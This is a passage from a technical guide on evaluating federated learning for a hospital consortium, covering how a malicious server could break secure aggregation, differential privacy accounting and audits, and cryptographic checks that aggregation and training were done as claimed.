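A malicious contractor that also controls the keys could defeat the protocol. The clients' public keys normally pass through the server, so the contractor could replace them with its own and learn every mask. It could also invent 19 clients, enrol one real hospital with them, and subtract the 19 invented updates from the total to recover the hospital's update.

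The contractor could estimate a single hospital's update just by changing who takes part. Suppose it runs round 17 with all 20 hospitals, then claims there was a fault and repeats the round from the same model without one of them. The difference between the two sums is roughly the missing hospital's update. The match would be exact, apart from rounding, if the hospitals' training involved no randomness.

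Finally, the contractor could send different models to different hospitals. If it sets the biases in one layer so low that no neuron is ever active, the gradient for that layer is zero. It could send this model to 19 hospitals and a working one to the twentieth. The sum for that layer would then be the twentieth hospital's gradient. *Setup Once, Secure Always* cites research on using inconsistent models like these to evade secure aggregation.

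### Formal analysis of the protocol

Protocols with so many messages and exceptions are easy to get wrong, so a reviewer should ask for a formal analysis, either a written proof or a machine-checked one. The reviewer should also check that its assumptions match the actual system.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) analyzes a protocol using Tamarin, a program that can prove properties of protocols under a simplified, symbolic model of cryptography. The analysis covers a malicious server. The goal is to show that the protocol's steps take effect in one consistent order, so that the server cannot show different clients different histories.

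The analysis simplifies the model by replacing a group of client auditors with a single honest one. Under a separate theorem, honest clients will very probably form the majority of any group that signs. The conclusion therefore depends on both the analysis and the theorem, and on whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a particular set of clients. The protocol also relies on attested hardware, so a vendor selling the 2017 protocol could not cite this analysis as evidence.

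The security theorem of Lesaignoux and colleagues assumes a public bulletin board where parties can add entries but not remove them, and one unambiguous final set of authenticated submissions per round. If the contractor could show the hospitals different sets, the theorem would not apply. Its privacy guarantee covers only the public record, not what the server sees.

### A checklist for the hospitals

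These weaknesses suggest five checks.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Each hospital's software refuses to help unmask a sum of fewer than, say, 18 updates, or to repeat a round with different members | One hospital's unusual data may stand out in the sum |
| Authenticated keys | The hospitals confirm each other's keys without going through the contractor | An intruder at a hospital can use its genuine key |
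| Identical models | In every round, the hospitals compare fingerprints of the model and training program they received | The contractor sends all of them the same malicious model |
| Formal analysis | A proof that allows for a malicious server, two colluding hospitals and dropouts | The software does not match the protocol |
| Leakage test | Attacks on the real architecture, batch size and number of local steps | A better attack succeeds |

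The fingerprints in the third check are cryptographic hashes, short codes that in practice differ whenever the files differ. Twenty hospitals can compare them in seconds. To rule out a malicious model sent to all of them, the hospitals would also have to review the architecture and starting parameters, and obtain proof that each new model is the correct result of the previous round.

A minimum of 18 would still leave 16 honest updates in the sum if two hospitals colluded with the contractor. It would also stop training whenever three hospitals were offline, which may be acceptable to institutions that expect to take part in every round. Secure aggregation also prevents the contractor from inspecting individual updates for signs of poisoning.

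### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

If a leakage test fails to recover a record, the update may still contain information about that record. A different starting guess, a better image generator or more computing time might reveal it.

Defences can also stop existing attacks without removing much of the information. Some early defences deleted the small values in a gradient or kept only the signs, which hampered attacks based on matching gradients. *Learning to Invert* (2022) instead trains a model to turn gradients back into data. An attacker can apply the defence to known examples and train on the results, so the model learns to recover data despite the defence.

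More recent defences have the same problem. Wang and Su add noise to selected high-frequency components of a network and report that leading attacks then produce unrecognisable images. This result does not establish what an attacker could do after studying many examples with the same noise. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, acknowledge that many defences perform poorly against adaptive attacks.

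Even a proof can have this problem if it assumes a naive attacker. Ren and Zhang's safety condition depends on how far the true record is from any record whose gradient equals the altered one. If a client added the same large, publicly known number to every gradient value, the defence could satisfy this condition, but an attacker who knew the number could undo the defence by subtracting it.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker when these were relaxed. The hospitals' tester should therefore report results both for an attacker who knows only what the contractor would know and for one with extra advantages.

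A failed test is more informative if the tester first confirms that the attack works in an easy case, such as one record and one local step, and then moves gradually towards the real settings. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* introduces another check, which follows the path from an uninformed guess to the true record. At each point, it tests whether a step towards the record improves the match more than random steps of the same size. If not, the attack failed because its objective did not guide it towards the record, though an attack with a different objective might still succeed.

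The tester also needs other patients' scans as a baseline, because an image generator trained on medical scans will produce a realistic scan even if the update contains no usable information. To show a leak, the reconstruction should resemble the true patient's scan more closely than it resembles the others. Averages can hide the worst cases, so the tester should also report how many individual records the attack recovered.

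If an attack recovers none of 300 randomly chosen records, the hospitals can conclude that its success rate is below 1%, with the same confidence as for the 300 held-out scans. With 1,000 records at each of the 20 hospitals, the attack could still recover the records of almost 200 patients. The 1% limit applies only to the attack they tested.

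## Checking a differential privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits what any attack could reveal about one person's data, whether or not a tester has tried that attack. A randomised algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

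Neighbouring datasets are identical except that one contains an extra unit of data, such as a patient's record. The output is everything the attacker can observe, which for a curious hospital means all 50 shared models.

Epsilon limits how much an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. If delta is negligible, the output can raise this to at most 23% when epsilon is 1, 69% when it is 3 and 94% when it is 5. The last figure comes from *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023).

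Delta is a small allowance for exceptions, and it should be far below one divided by the number of patients. If the hospitals hold 20,000 records, an algorithm that publishes one of them at random satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/20,000.

### A record, a patient or a whole hospital

A vendor can choose the unit in which neighbouring datasets differ. Record-level protection corresponds to what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls *event-level privacy*, where the datasets differ in a single transaction or row. *The Local Model*, from the open-source project OpenDP, illustrates the choice with taxi trips. An event-level guarantee hides whether someone took a particular trip but may reveal roughly how many they took, whereas a person-level guarantee hides whether they took any.

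Patients often have several scans. If delta is zero, a record-level epsilon of 1 allows an epsilon of up to 10 for a patient with ten scans, and up to 1,000 for a hospital with 1,000 records. A record-level guarantee therefore puts practically no limit on what an attacker could learn about a hospital as a whole, such as whether it took part.

A hospital-level epsilon of 1, by contrast, protects every patient who attended only one hospital at least that strongly. The consortium's claim about the shared model concerns patients, so patient-level protection would fit it best. To provide it, each hospital would have to group its records by patient and limit each patient's total influence. A patient who attended two hospitals could still have twice the intended influence unless the hospitals matched their records.

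### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method for protecting a whole client is differentially private federated averaging. Each client first clips its update, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit $C$:

$$\bar\Delta_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right).$$

With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping bounds how far any client can move the sum, which also restricts a client that sends a poisoned update. Someone then adds Gaussian noise to the sum. With $K$ clients, the new model is

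$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar\Delta_k + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

The noise multiplier $\sigma$ is the ratio of the noise in each parameter to the clipping limit. A hospital can protect records instead of clients by using DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise at every training step.

A privacy accountant is a calculation that combines the losses from all the rounds. When every client takes part in every round, $T$ rounds have a combined loss of $\mu = \sqrt{T}/\sigma$. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, give the exact conversion to epsilon and delta, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

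$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^2 - 2\varepsilon}{2\mu}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2 + 2\varepsilon}{2\mu}\right).$$

For one round and a delta of one in a million, a noise multiplier of 1.54 gives an epsilon of 3. If the hospitals used the same multiplier for 50 rounds, epsilon would rise to about 32. To keep it at 3, they would need to increase the multiplier by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, to about 10.9. If the contractor then ran 80 rounds instead of 50, epsilon would be about 3.9.

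Some privacy accounting methods give a lower epsilon when the server picks clients at random, because an attacker can't be sure who took part. The hospitals cannot claim this reduction at the client level, because all of them take part in every round. Andrew and colleagues add that real federated systems do not sample clients independently, although these calculations often assume they do.

### Who adds the noise

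If the contractor adds the noise, the hospitals must trust it to do so and to ignore the exact sum, which it sees first. This protects patients from people who hold the shared model, but not from the contractor. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) instead assumes that attested hardware adds the noise before releasing the sum to the server, in which case the hospitals would have to trust the hardware.

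Each hospital could also add enough noise to protect its own contribution completely. It would then need to trust only its own software, but the average would contain more noise. For a noise multiplier of 10.9, a million parameters and 1,000 records per hospital, the table shows the typical length of the noise in the average as a multiple of the true average's maximum possible length. The record-level row assumes one training step on all the data per round.

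| What the guarantee protects | One party adds noise to the sum | Every hospital adds full noise |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| One hospital | 545 | 2,440 |

Noise partly cancels over many rounds, so a model can learn even when the noise is larger than the average update. But noise 545 times as large as the average update would almost certainly ruin the diagnostic model. The hospitals can realistically hope for record-level or perhaps patient-level protection. Hospital-level protection would require many more hospitals or a much larger epsilon.

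With secure aggregation, each hospital could add a twentieth of the required variance, so that the total noise is the same as if one party had added it all. Each hospital would then depend on the others, because two compromised hospitals could leave out their shares or reveal them to the contractor, which could subtract them. The other 18 can compensate by each adding noise with a standard deviation about 5% larger. A cryptographic proof or attested hardware could provide evidence that a party added its noise.

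### From attack results to a lower bound

The accountant gives an upper bound on epsilon if the software matches the mathematics. A privacy audit estimates a lower bound. The auditor trains many models, half with a chosen record (a canary) and half without it, then attacks each model to guess whether its training data included the canary. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary that the attack identifies correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without it that the attack wrongly flags.

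If $S$ is the set of outputs that the attack flags, the definition of differential privacy requires $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$. Rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

With a true positive rate of 0.30, a false positive rate of 0.02 and a delta of 0.00001, the result is $\ln(0.29999/0.02)$, or about 2.7.

This inequality holds for the attack's true rates, but the auditor observes only a sample. Two false positives in 100 models could easily come from an attack with a 5% false positive rate. The auditor must therefore use a lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and an upper one for the false positive rate. The table uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates these limits from the binomial distribution. Each limit has 97.5% confidence, so both hold with at least 95% confidence.

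| Models with and without the canary | Lower limit for TPR | Upper limit for FPR | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 0.212 | 0.070 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.272 | 0.031 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 of each | 0.291 | 0.023 | 2.5 |

If the vendor had promised an epsilon of 2, the raw rates in every row would suggest a violation, but the audit with 100 models of each kind would not support that conclusion. A small audit also cannot demonstrate a high epsilon. Even a perfect attack on 100 models of each kind would give a lower bound of only about 3.3. *UniAud* (2025) notes that the number of observations limits the largest bound an audit can report.

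Most attacks produce a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a positive guess. Dorseuil and colleagues found that many published audits tried several thresholds and reported the one with the highest bound. This makes the stated confidence level wrong, because the highest bound is partly due to luck. They simulated 10,000 audits of a mechanism whose true privacy loss they knew, using the best possible attack. In the worst setting, 19.4% of the supposed 95% lower bounds were above the true value, when at most 5% should have been, and more data made the problem worse.

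The auditor can avoid this by fixing the threshold in advance or choosing it on separate data. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a five-fold method as a reasonable default. It splits the scores into five parts, picks a threshold on one part and calculates a bound on the other four, then repeats this for each part. If each bound is calculated at 99% confidence, the auditor can report the highest of the five at 95% confidence. The auditor must choose the method before seeing the scores, because picking the best of several valid methods afterward would bring the bias back.

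In recalculations of earlier audits, the best valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower than those from the uncorrected methods. For one audit of a model with a theoretical epsilon of 4, the bound fell from 3.11 to 1.84. The valid methods are conservative, so bias does not explain the whole difference.

### Audits designed for federated learning

The hospitals could not practically train their model thousands of times. CANIFE, a method published by Maddock and colleagues in 2022, avoids the need to by auditing individual training rounds. A rogue client designs a training example, called a canary, whose gradient is almost perpendicular to the other clients' updates. The system runs practice rounds that do not change the shared model, and the client includes the canary in about half of them. The audit then checks how far each round's noisy sum of updates points in the canary's direction.

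The resulting epsilon per round was four to five times lower than the theoretical bound in realistic settings. For a model trained on celebrity photographs with a theoretical epsilon of 50, the measured value for the whole run was about 6. But the attacker could choose only a training example, not an arbitrary update, and this limit may explain part of the gap. Maddock and colleagues also picked the threshold that gave the highest epsilon, the practice that Dorseuil and colleagues criticise. The hospitals could not promise an epsilon of 6 on this evidence.

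Andrew and colleagues avoided extra rounds by adding canary clients that send random updates during normal training. Afterwards, they measured the cosine of the angle between each canary's update and the final model. In a million dimensions, the cosine between a random update and an unrelated model is typically about 0.001, so consistently higher values show that the model has retained the canaries' updates. The method fits a normal distribution to the canaries' cosines and calculates epsilon by comparing that distribution with the known one for canaries left out of training.

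The first experiment simulated a single addition of Gaussian noise, for which the correct epsilon can be calculated. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the epsilon estimates over 50 simulations.

| Analytical epsilon | Estimate with 10,000 parameters | Estimate with 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 ± 0.41 | 0.99 ± 0.14 |
| 3 | 3.00 ± 0.46 | 2.96 ± 0.15 |
| 10 | 9.89 ± 0.71 | 10.0 ± 0.23 |

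These estimates are accurate but are not lower bounds. An estimate centred on the true value will be too high about half the time, while a valid 95% lower bound may be too high at most 5% of the time. The difference was large when Andrew and colleagues trained a word-prediction model on posts by 341,000 users of the website Stack Overflow.

| Analytical epsilon | Estimate, attacker sees all updates | 95% lower bound, all updates | Estimate, final model only | 95% lower bound, final model only |
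|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimate of 382 exceeds the proven maximum of 300, so it cannot be a valid lower bound. Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimates are not formal bounds on the worst-case leakage. The lower estimates cover only what the final model leaks, but the hospitals see the shared model in every round. Each canary in this experiment also took part only once, whereas a hospital takes part 50 times. Estimates rose sharply when canaries took part up to eight times.

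The number of canaries is another obstacle for small federations. Andrew and colleagues added 1,000 canary clients to the Stack Overflow population, and the model's accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. A federation of 20 hospitals cannot add that many, because the canaries would outnumber the hospitals 50 to 1.

### Auditing in a single run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced a different one-run audit in 2023. The auditor prepares many canary records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training one model, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip the doubtful ones. If delta is zero and epsilon is 1, at most 73% of guesses can be correct on average. If 800 of 1,000 guesses are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least about 1.25.

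The guesses all depend on the same model, so the usual confidence limits for independent trials do not apply directly. Steinke and colleagues proved a bound that accounts for this dependence, but it includes a penalty that grows with the number of canaries times delta. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a delta of 0.01 in which the method gave no useful result with more than 100 canaries.

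Xiang and colleagues remove this penalty by comparing the audit with an idealised one whose guesses are independent. They also account for the auditor keeping only the most confident guesses, which should be more accurate than average. Their bound approached the true epsilon when they audited simple Gaussian noise with enough canaries. For DP-SGD on a real learning task, they claim better bounds than earlier one-run methods and a strong bound at an epsilon of 8, but not a tight one.

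Agrawal, Wei and colleagues argue in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) that turning scores into yes-or-no guesses wastes information. They combine the canaries' signals into a sum whose distribution approaches normal as the number of signals grows, and they report tighter bounds from one run. Their result for DP-SGD assumes the auditor can see inside the training process. A reviewer should ask how accurate the normal approximation is for the number of signals in a particular audit.

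Selection bias affects one-run audits too, because auditors can choose how many guesses to keep after seeing the scores. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated Steinke and colleagues' experiment on an image classifier with 5,000 canaries. At a theoretical epsilon of 1, the best valid method lowered the bound from 0.55 to 0.36. At an epsilon of 8, it lowered the bound from 3.57 to about 3.1.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that audits can come within 30% of the theoretical epsilon against a broad range of attackers. It credits early results of this kind to audits in which the attacker controls a canary's gradient. Dorseuil and colleagues rechecked one of those audits and found that its bounds fell from 78–88% of the theoretical epsilon to 46–75% for epsilons of 4 and above. A large gap between an audit's bound and the theoretical epsilon may therefore mean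 that the audit is weak, and does not justify using less noise.

A one-run audit is practical for the hospitals only with canary records. Even then, 5,000 canaries would add about 2,500 artificial scans to 20,000 real ones, which could harm the model. The hospitals could instead audit a trial model that they never use for patients, provided the trial uses the same software and settings.

### Faults that an audit can expose

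Dorseuil and colleagues list wrongly scaled noise, faulty sampling and failure to limit the influence of individual records among the errors that break a guarantee. Xiang and colleagues list two others, rounding errors in computer arithmetic and poor handling of random seeds. An audit can find such faults only if its canary and attack suit them.

| Fault | Effect | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The program clips the average instead of each update | One client's influence has no fixed limit | A canary client that sends a very large update |
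| The noise is missing or too small | The true epsilon exceeds the claim | A strong canary and an attacker who sees every round |
| Every round reuses the same noise | Subtracting one round from another removes it | A canary that joins only some rounds |
| The accountant assumes random participation | The reported epsilon is too low | A canary that participates as often as a real client |
| The program protects records but the claim is about patients | Patients with many records get less protection | An artificial patient with many scans |

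An audit may still miss a serious error. In the one-round example, halving the noise by mistake would raise epsilon from 3 to about 6.6. If an audit of the faulty program gave a lower bound of 2, the program would still appear to meet its stated epsilon of 3. The auditor should first test the audit on a copy of the software with a deliberate fault, such as halved noise, to check that it can detect an error of that size. A reviewer should also read the code, since unclipped updates or a reused seed may be easier to find there.

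### Evaluating a vendor's claim

NIST Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid and describes common pitfalls, called privacy hazards. It gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. The hospitals should ask such a vendor for epsilon, delta, the unit of privacy, the number of rounds and the privacy accountant's assumptions. They should also find out who adds the noise and who sees the data before it is added.

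Slides from an early presentation of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* describe two hazards that epsilon does not measure. Noise affects small groups more, so the hospitals should report the model's accuracy separately for rare diseases and smaller patient groups. Differential privacy also doesn't necessarily protect stored data if someone breaks into the server. The hospitals would need separate evidence that the contractor deletes or secures any exact sums it receives.

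Google has published parameters for a deployed system, a model that predicts the next word on its Spanish-language phone keyboard. McMahan and Thakurta describe it in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022). The guarantee protects a user's whole contribution and has a value of $\rho = 0.81$ in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant in which the losses from successive rounds simply add up. The standard conversion is

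$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} ,$$

which gives an epsilon of about 9.4 for a delta of $10^{-10}$.

In principle, an epsilon this high would let an attacker go from 10% suspicion to more than 99.9% certainty. But this is a worst-case limit that allows for an attacker who knows every other user's data. Keyboard models also spread the noise over far more clients. In a similar deployment that Andrew and colleagues cite, almost every language had more than 3 million clients.

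## Verifying that clients and server computed what they claim

A calculated epsilon applies to the hospitals' model only if someone adds the agreed noise and the contractor stops after 50 rounds. Secure aggregation doesn't enforce either condition, and it doesn't stop the contractor from adding up 19 updates and presenting the result as the total of 20.

Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 13 systems that use zero-knowledge proofs or attested hardware to check the computations of clients and servers. Ten check that the server combined the updates by the agreed rule, and six check local training. Only two check that the server included the right updates, and only three check that it gave everyone the same result, although Rizzini and colleagues rate both checks as easy to add. A system that checks only the averaging rule would accept a correctly computed average even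 if the server had averaged the wrong set of updates.

### Checking a sum without seeing its parts

Some commitments are additively homomorphic, which means that multiplying them together gives a commitment to the sum of the secret numbers. In a miniature version of the standard scheme, named after Pedersen, a client commits to a value $x$ by picking a random number $r$ and publishing

$$C = 2^x \cdot 3^r \bmod 23 .$$

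| Client | Value $x$ | Random number $r$ | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | |

The clients send both numbers through secure aggregation, so the server learns only the totals, 7 and 9, and announces them. Anyone can then multiply the three commitments, which gives 96, or 4 modulo 23, and confirm that $2^7 \cdot 3^9$ also equals 4 modulo 23. If the server left out client C, it would announce 6 and 4. These give 9, so the check would fail.

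Without the random number, an observer could compute $2^x$ for every plausible value and see which one matched. The check also depends on nobody knowing which power of 2 equals 3 modulo 23. That power is easy to find here, because $2^8 = 256$, which is 3 modulo 23. A server that knew this could announce false totals of 8 and 2 and still pass. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the power by searching for it, but whoever picked the two bases might have known it from the start, so the hospitals should ask how the designers generated the bases.

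One commitment can cover a whole update if every parameter has its own base. The hospital still has to compute a million powers in each round, and much of the later research is on reducing this work.

### From VerifyNet to signatures that add up

VerifyNet and VeriFL, both published in 2020, introduced verifiable aggregation, according to *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026). Both use homomorphic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the clients' updates that can be combined into the fingerprint of their sum. Rizzini and colleagues point out that VerifyNet's check needs secret values that a trusted authority hands out at the start, so a regulator outside the federation could not repeat it later. zkFL (2023) removes this restriction by having the server publish a zero-knowledge proof of the average, which anyone can verify.

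LightVeriFL (2024) saves time by checking several rounds in one batch. Qin and colleagues timed it at 39 seconds per round for a network with about 0.3 million parameters and 1,934 seconds for one with about 11 million, and they consider such times impractical for large networks. But the time per million parameters is similar in both cases, at two to three minutes. The hospitals would spend a little over two hours on verification in the whole run, a delay they could easily accept.

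*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hashes with signatures. Each client signs its update with its own key, and the server combines the signatures into one that is valid only for the sum. To verify it, a client needs every contributor's public key, so it can see whether the list of contributors is complete. The combined signature does not reveal the individual updates. A trusted party must generate the public parameters before training but can go offline afterwards.

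Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, uses much simpler arithmetic. Each client multiplies its parameters by the numbers in a secret key and adds up the results to get a tag. With the key (3, 7) and arithmetic modulo 101, three clients would compute these tags:

| Client | Update | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 5) | 41 |
| B | (4, 1) | 19 |
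| C | (1, 3) | 24 |
| Sum | (7, 9) | 84 |

The tag of the summed update, $3 \times 7 + 7 \times 9 = 84$, equals the sum of the tags. If a server changed the total to (8, 9), its tag would be 87. But a server that knew the key could add 7 to the first number and subtract 3 from the second, and the tag would still be 84. The clients know the key, so one of them could reveal it to the server. Zhou assumes that clients follow the protocol and that the two servers do not collude, and explicitly excludes the case where a server and a client forge a result together.

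The scheme takes a client only 18 milliseconds for 20,000 parameters, but it does not suit a federation that has one contractor and expects two compromised members. Its speed also does not show that it is sound. Zhou notes that other researchers have broken the security of VOSA, an earlier scheme with two parties on the server side.

All these checks start from a list of contributions, and the contractor may control what goes on the list. George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) state in *PoCoFL* that their proof of correct aggregation covers only the recorded set, not every update that a client sent. The hospitals expect all 20 members in every round, so their software can reject any round whose list is missing a member.

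### Short-lived backdoors as evidence of inclusion

In March 2026, Qin and colleagues proposed a way for clients to check the server without cryptographic proofs of the sum. In each round, one client secretly acts as verifier. It adds a small pattern of $2 \times 2$ pixels to some of its images, gives them a label of its choice, and computes the gradient that would train the model to associate the pattern with that label. It multiplies this gradient by ten, so that the effect is not lost in averaging, and adds it to its normal update. When the new shared model arrives, the client tests it on the altered images. If the model gives at least 70% of them the chosen label, the client concludes that the server included its update.

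In experiments on three image datasets, the attack success rate stayed above 70% with an honest server and fell to about 10% when the server omitted the verifier's update. Later training on clean data erased the pattern. The method took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds per round and was 99 to 1,877 times faster than LightVeriFL.

If the server omits a fraction $\rho$ of the clients in $k$ rounds, Qin and colleagues calculate the chance of detection as

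$$P = 1 - (1-\rho)^k .$$

For a contractor that leaves out one hospital of 20, this gives 5% for a single round and 92% for all 50. But the formula assumes each round's verifier is drawn independently at random, while the protocol uses a fixed order that repeats every 20 rounds. A contractor that omitted the same hospital for 20 rounds in a row would therefore be certain to omit it in a round when it was the verifier. However, the verifier broadcasts whether it accepts the round. If the contractor could tell who sent these messages, it would know the whole order after 20 rounds and could then safely omit any hospital that was not that round's verifier.

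The contractor could also include all 20 updates and then add a backdoor of its own. The verifier's pattern would probably still work, so the test would miss the addition. Another problem is that a filter against poisoning should reject a magnified update with a hidden trigger. At the end of the protocol, each client privately fine-tunes the model to remove leftover patterns, so the hospitals would have 20 slightly different diagnostic models to validate. For a model of their size, the slower cryptographic check looks like the better choice.

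### Proving that a hospital trained as agreed

A proof of training has to cover the arithmetic of every step. The hospital translates its training program into equations over whole numbers, then proves in zero knowledge that it knows values satisfying all of them. Some operations take many equations to express, such as the comparison in ReLU, a common function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

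*zkDL* (2023) made such proofs more efficient by having the prover commit to the weights and gradients of every step. The proof for one step can then refer to committed weights without waiting for the previous step's proof, so the prover can work on many layers and steps in parallel. The prover can also batch operations of similar size into one proof.

Producing proofs is still slow. Rizzini and colleagues cite 6 to 22 minutes per training step for medium-sized image networks. At that rate, a hospital that takes 100 steps per round would need 10 to 37 hours for each round, and three to eleven weeks for all 50 rounds. Checking a proof can take less than a second, so almost all the work falls on the hospitals, each of which would need to produce its own proofs.

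In another approach, proof of learning, the trainer saves snapshots during training so that a verifier can repeat parts of it and compare the results. Deng (2026), in *Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks*, observes that this can take nearly as much computation as training the model again. The verifier would also need the training records, which the hospitals cannot hand over. Deng instead embeds a chain of watermarks in the model during training, which reduces the computation needed for verification to between 1.5% and 10% of the usual method's. This evidence is less direct, because a watermark may show that somebody did the training but not that they used the agreed records.

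### Spot checks

A verifier can avoid most of the work by checking only a random sample of the training. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, a 2026 thesis from the University of Waterloo, describes a protocol called RIV that works this way. The client trains, commits to a complete transcript of the computation, and only then learns which layers it must prove. If the client knew the selection in advance, it could compute those layers honestly and make up the rest. The contractor should not choose the layers alone, because it could warn a hospital it was colluding with. Instead, several hospitals could contribute random numbers that together determine the selection.

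Suppose a cheating client has corrupted a fraction $q$ of the layers open to challenge, and the verifier checks $k$ of them. The thesis bounds the chance that the round passes by

$$(1-q)^k + k\,\varepsilon_{\text{crypto}} + \delta_{\text{fp}} .$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{crypto}}$ is the small chance that a wrong result for one layer passes the cryptographic check. $\delta_{\text{fp}}$ allows for rounding. Computers round after each operation, so two honest machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. RIV therefore accepts any result within limits derived from an analysis of rounding errors.

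If 10% of the layers are corrupt and the verifier checks three, the client passes a round with probability $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, ignoring the two small terms. The table shows the chance of catching the client in this and other cases.

| Corrupted layers | Checks per round | Caught if it cheats in one round | Caught if it cheats in all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 27% | over 99.9999% |
| 10% | 29 | 95% | almost certain |
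| 1% | 3 | 3% | 78% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% | almost certain |

The thesis reports more than 99.99% detection with three checks per round over 50 rounds. That rate requires the client to corrupt about 6% or more of the layers in every round. A hospital that falsified one of its 100 training steps would corrupt about 1%, if any step can be checked. The number of checks should therefore depend on how much damage a single false update could do. A 27% chance of being caught may not deter an intruder, who has little to lose.

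RIV reduces the computation each check needs by using proofs designed for particular operations. The usual method of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications, but the work of producing a zkMaP proof grows only with $n^2$. The proof is 320 bytes and takes 3.68 milliseconds to check. zkExp is a similar method for exponentiation, with proofs of 160 bytes, or 256 for a batch. Three checks per hospital per round come to 3,000 over the whole run. If each needed one zkMaP proof, verifying them all would take 11 seconds.

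### Proving that the noise was random

A hospital that must add noise for differential privacy could add none, or could choose values that change the model in a way it wants. The verifier cannot detect this from the values alone, since any single number might have come from an honest draw. One solution is for the hospital to commit to a secret random seed before the verifier sends it a random number. The hospital then derives its noise from both and proves in zero knowledge that it did so, which prevents either side from controlling the noise.

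Rizzini and colleagues describe several versions of this idea. Some only fix the seed in advance, while others prove the entire noise calculation. Two of the federated systems they reviewed use verifiable random functions, which produce random-looking numbers and a proof that the key holder calculated them correctly.

Confidential-DPproof, which Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2024, covers all of DP-SGD for a single trainer. The trainer proves that it sampled records, clipped gradients and added noise as agreed, and an auditor receives a certificate of epsilon and delta without seeing the data or the model. The certificate supports an upper bound on epsilon for that run, assuming the privacy accountant's mathematics is right, whereas a privacy audit gives a lower bound.

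Valid proofs do not remove the need for the extra 5% of noise that makes up for two compromised members, because a hospital can prove that it added its share of the noise and still reveal that share to the contractor.

### Proving a test result or compliance with a rule

A client can prove a narrower claim about the outcome of training instead of proving that it carried out every step correctly. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), clients prove that the shared model's loss on their own data is below a threshold, without revealing the loss itself. A proof takes about half a second for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

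Commey and colleagues describe a proof that runs the model on the client's data, but their implementation is fast because it checks only the comparison with the threshold, a limitation they acknowledge. A client could enter any low number and get a valid proof. A reviewer should always ask for the exact statement that a proof establishes and compare it with the code that generates the proof.

In PoCoFL, the members agree before training on rules, which George and colleagues call policies. In the basic version, a client commits to its dataset and update, then proves that the updated model's loss on those data is below a limit. It also proves how many records it committed to, so it can't claim extra weight by overstating that number. On a powerful server, with only four small images in the calculation, each proof took 80 seconds to produce and 0.9 seconds to check. Proofs for more elaborate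 rules, for models that learn a series of tasks or adapt to each client, took 9 to 11 minutes.

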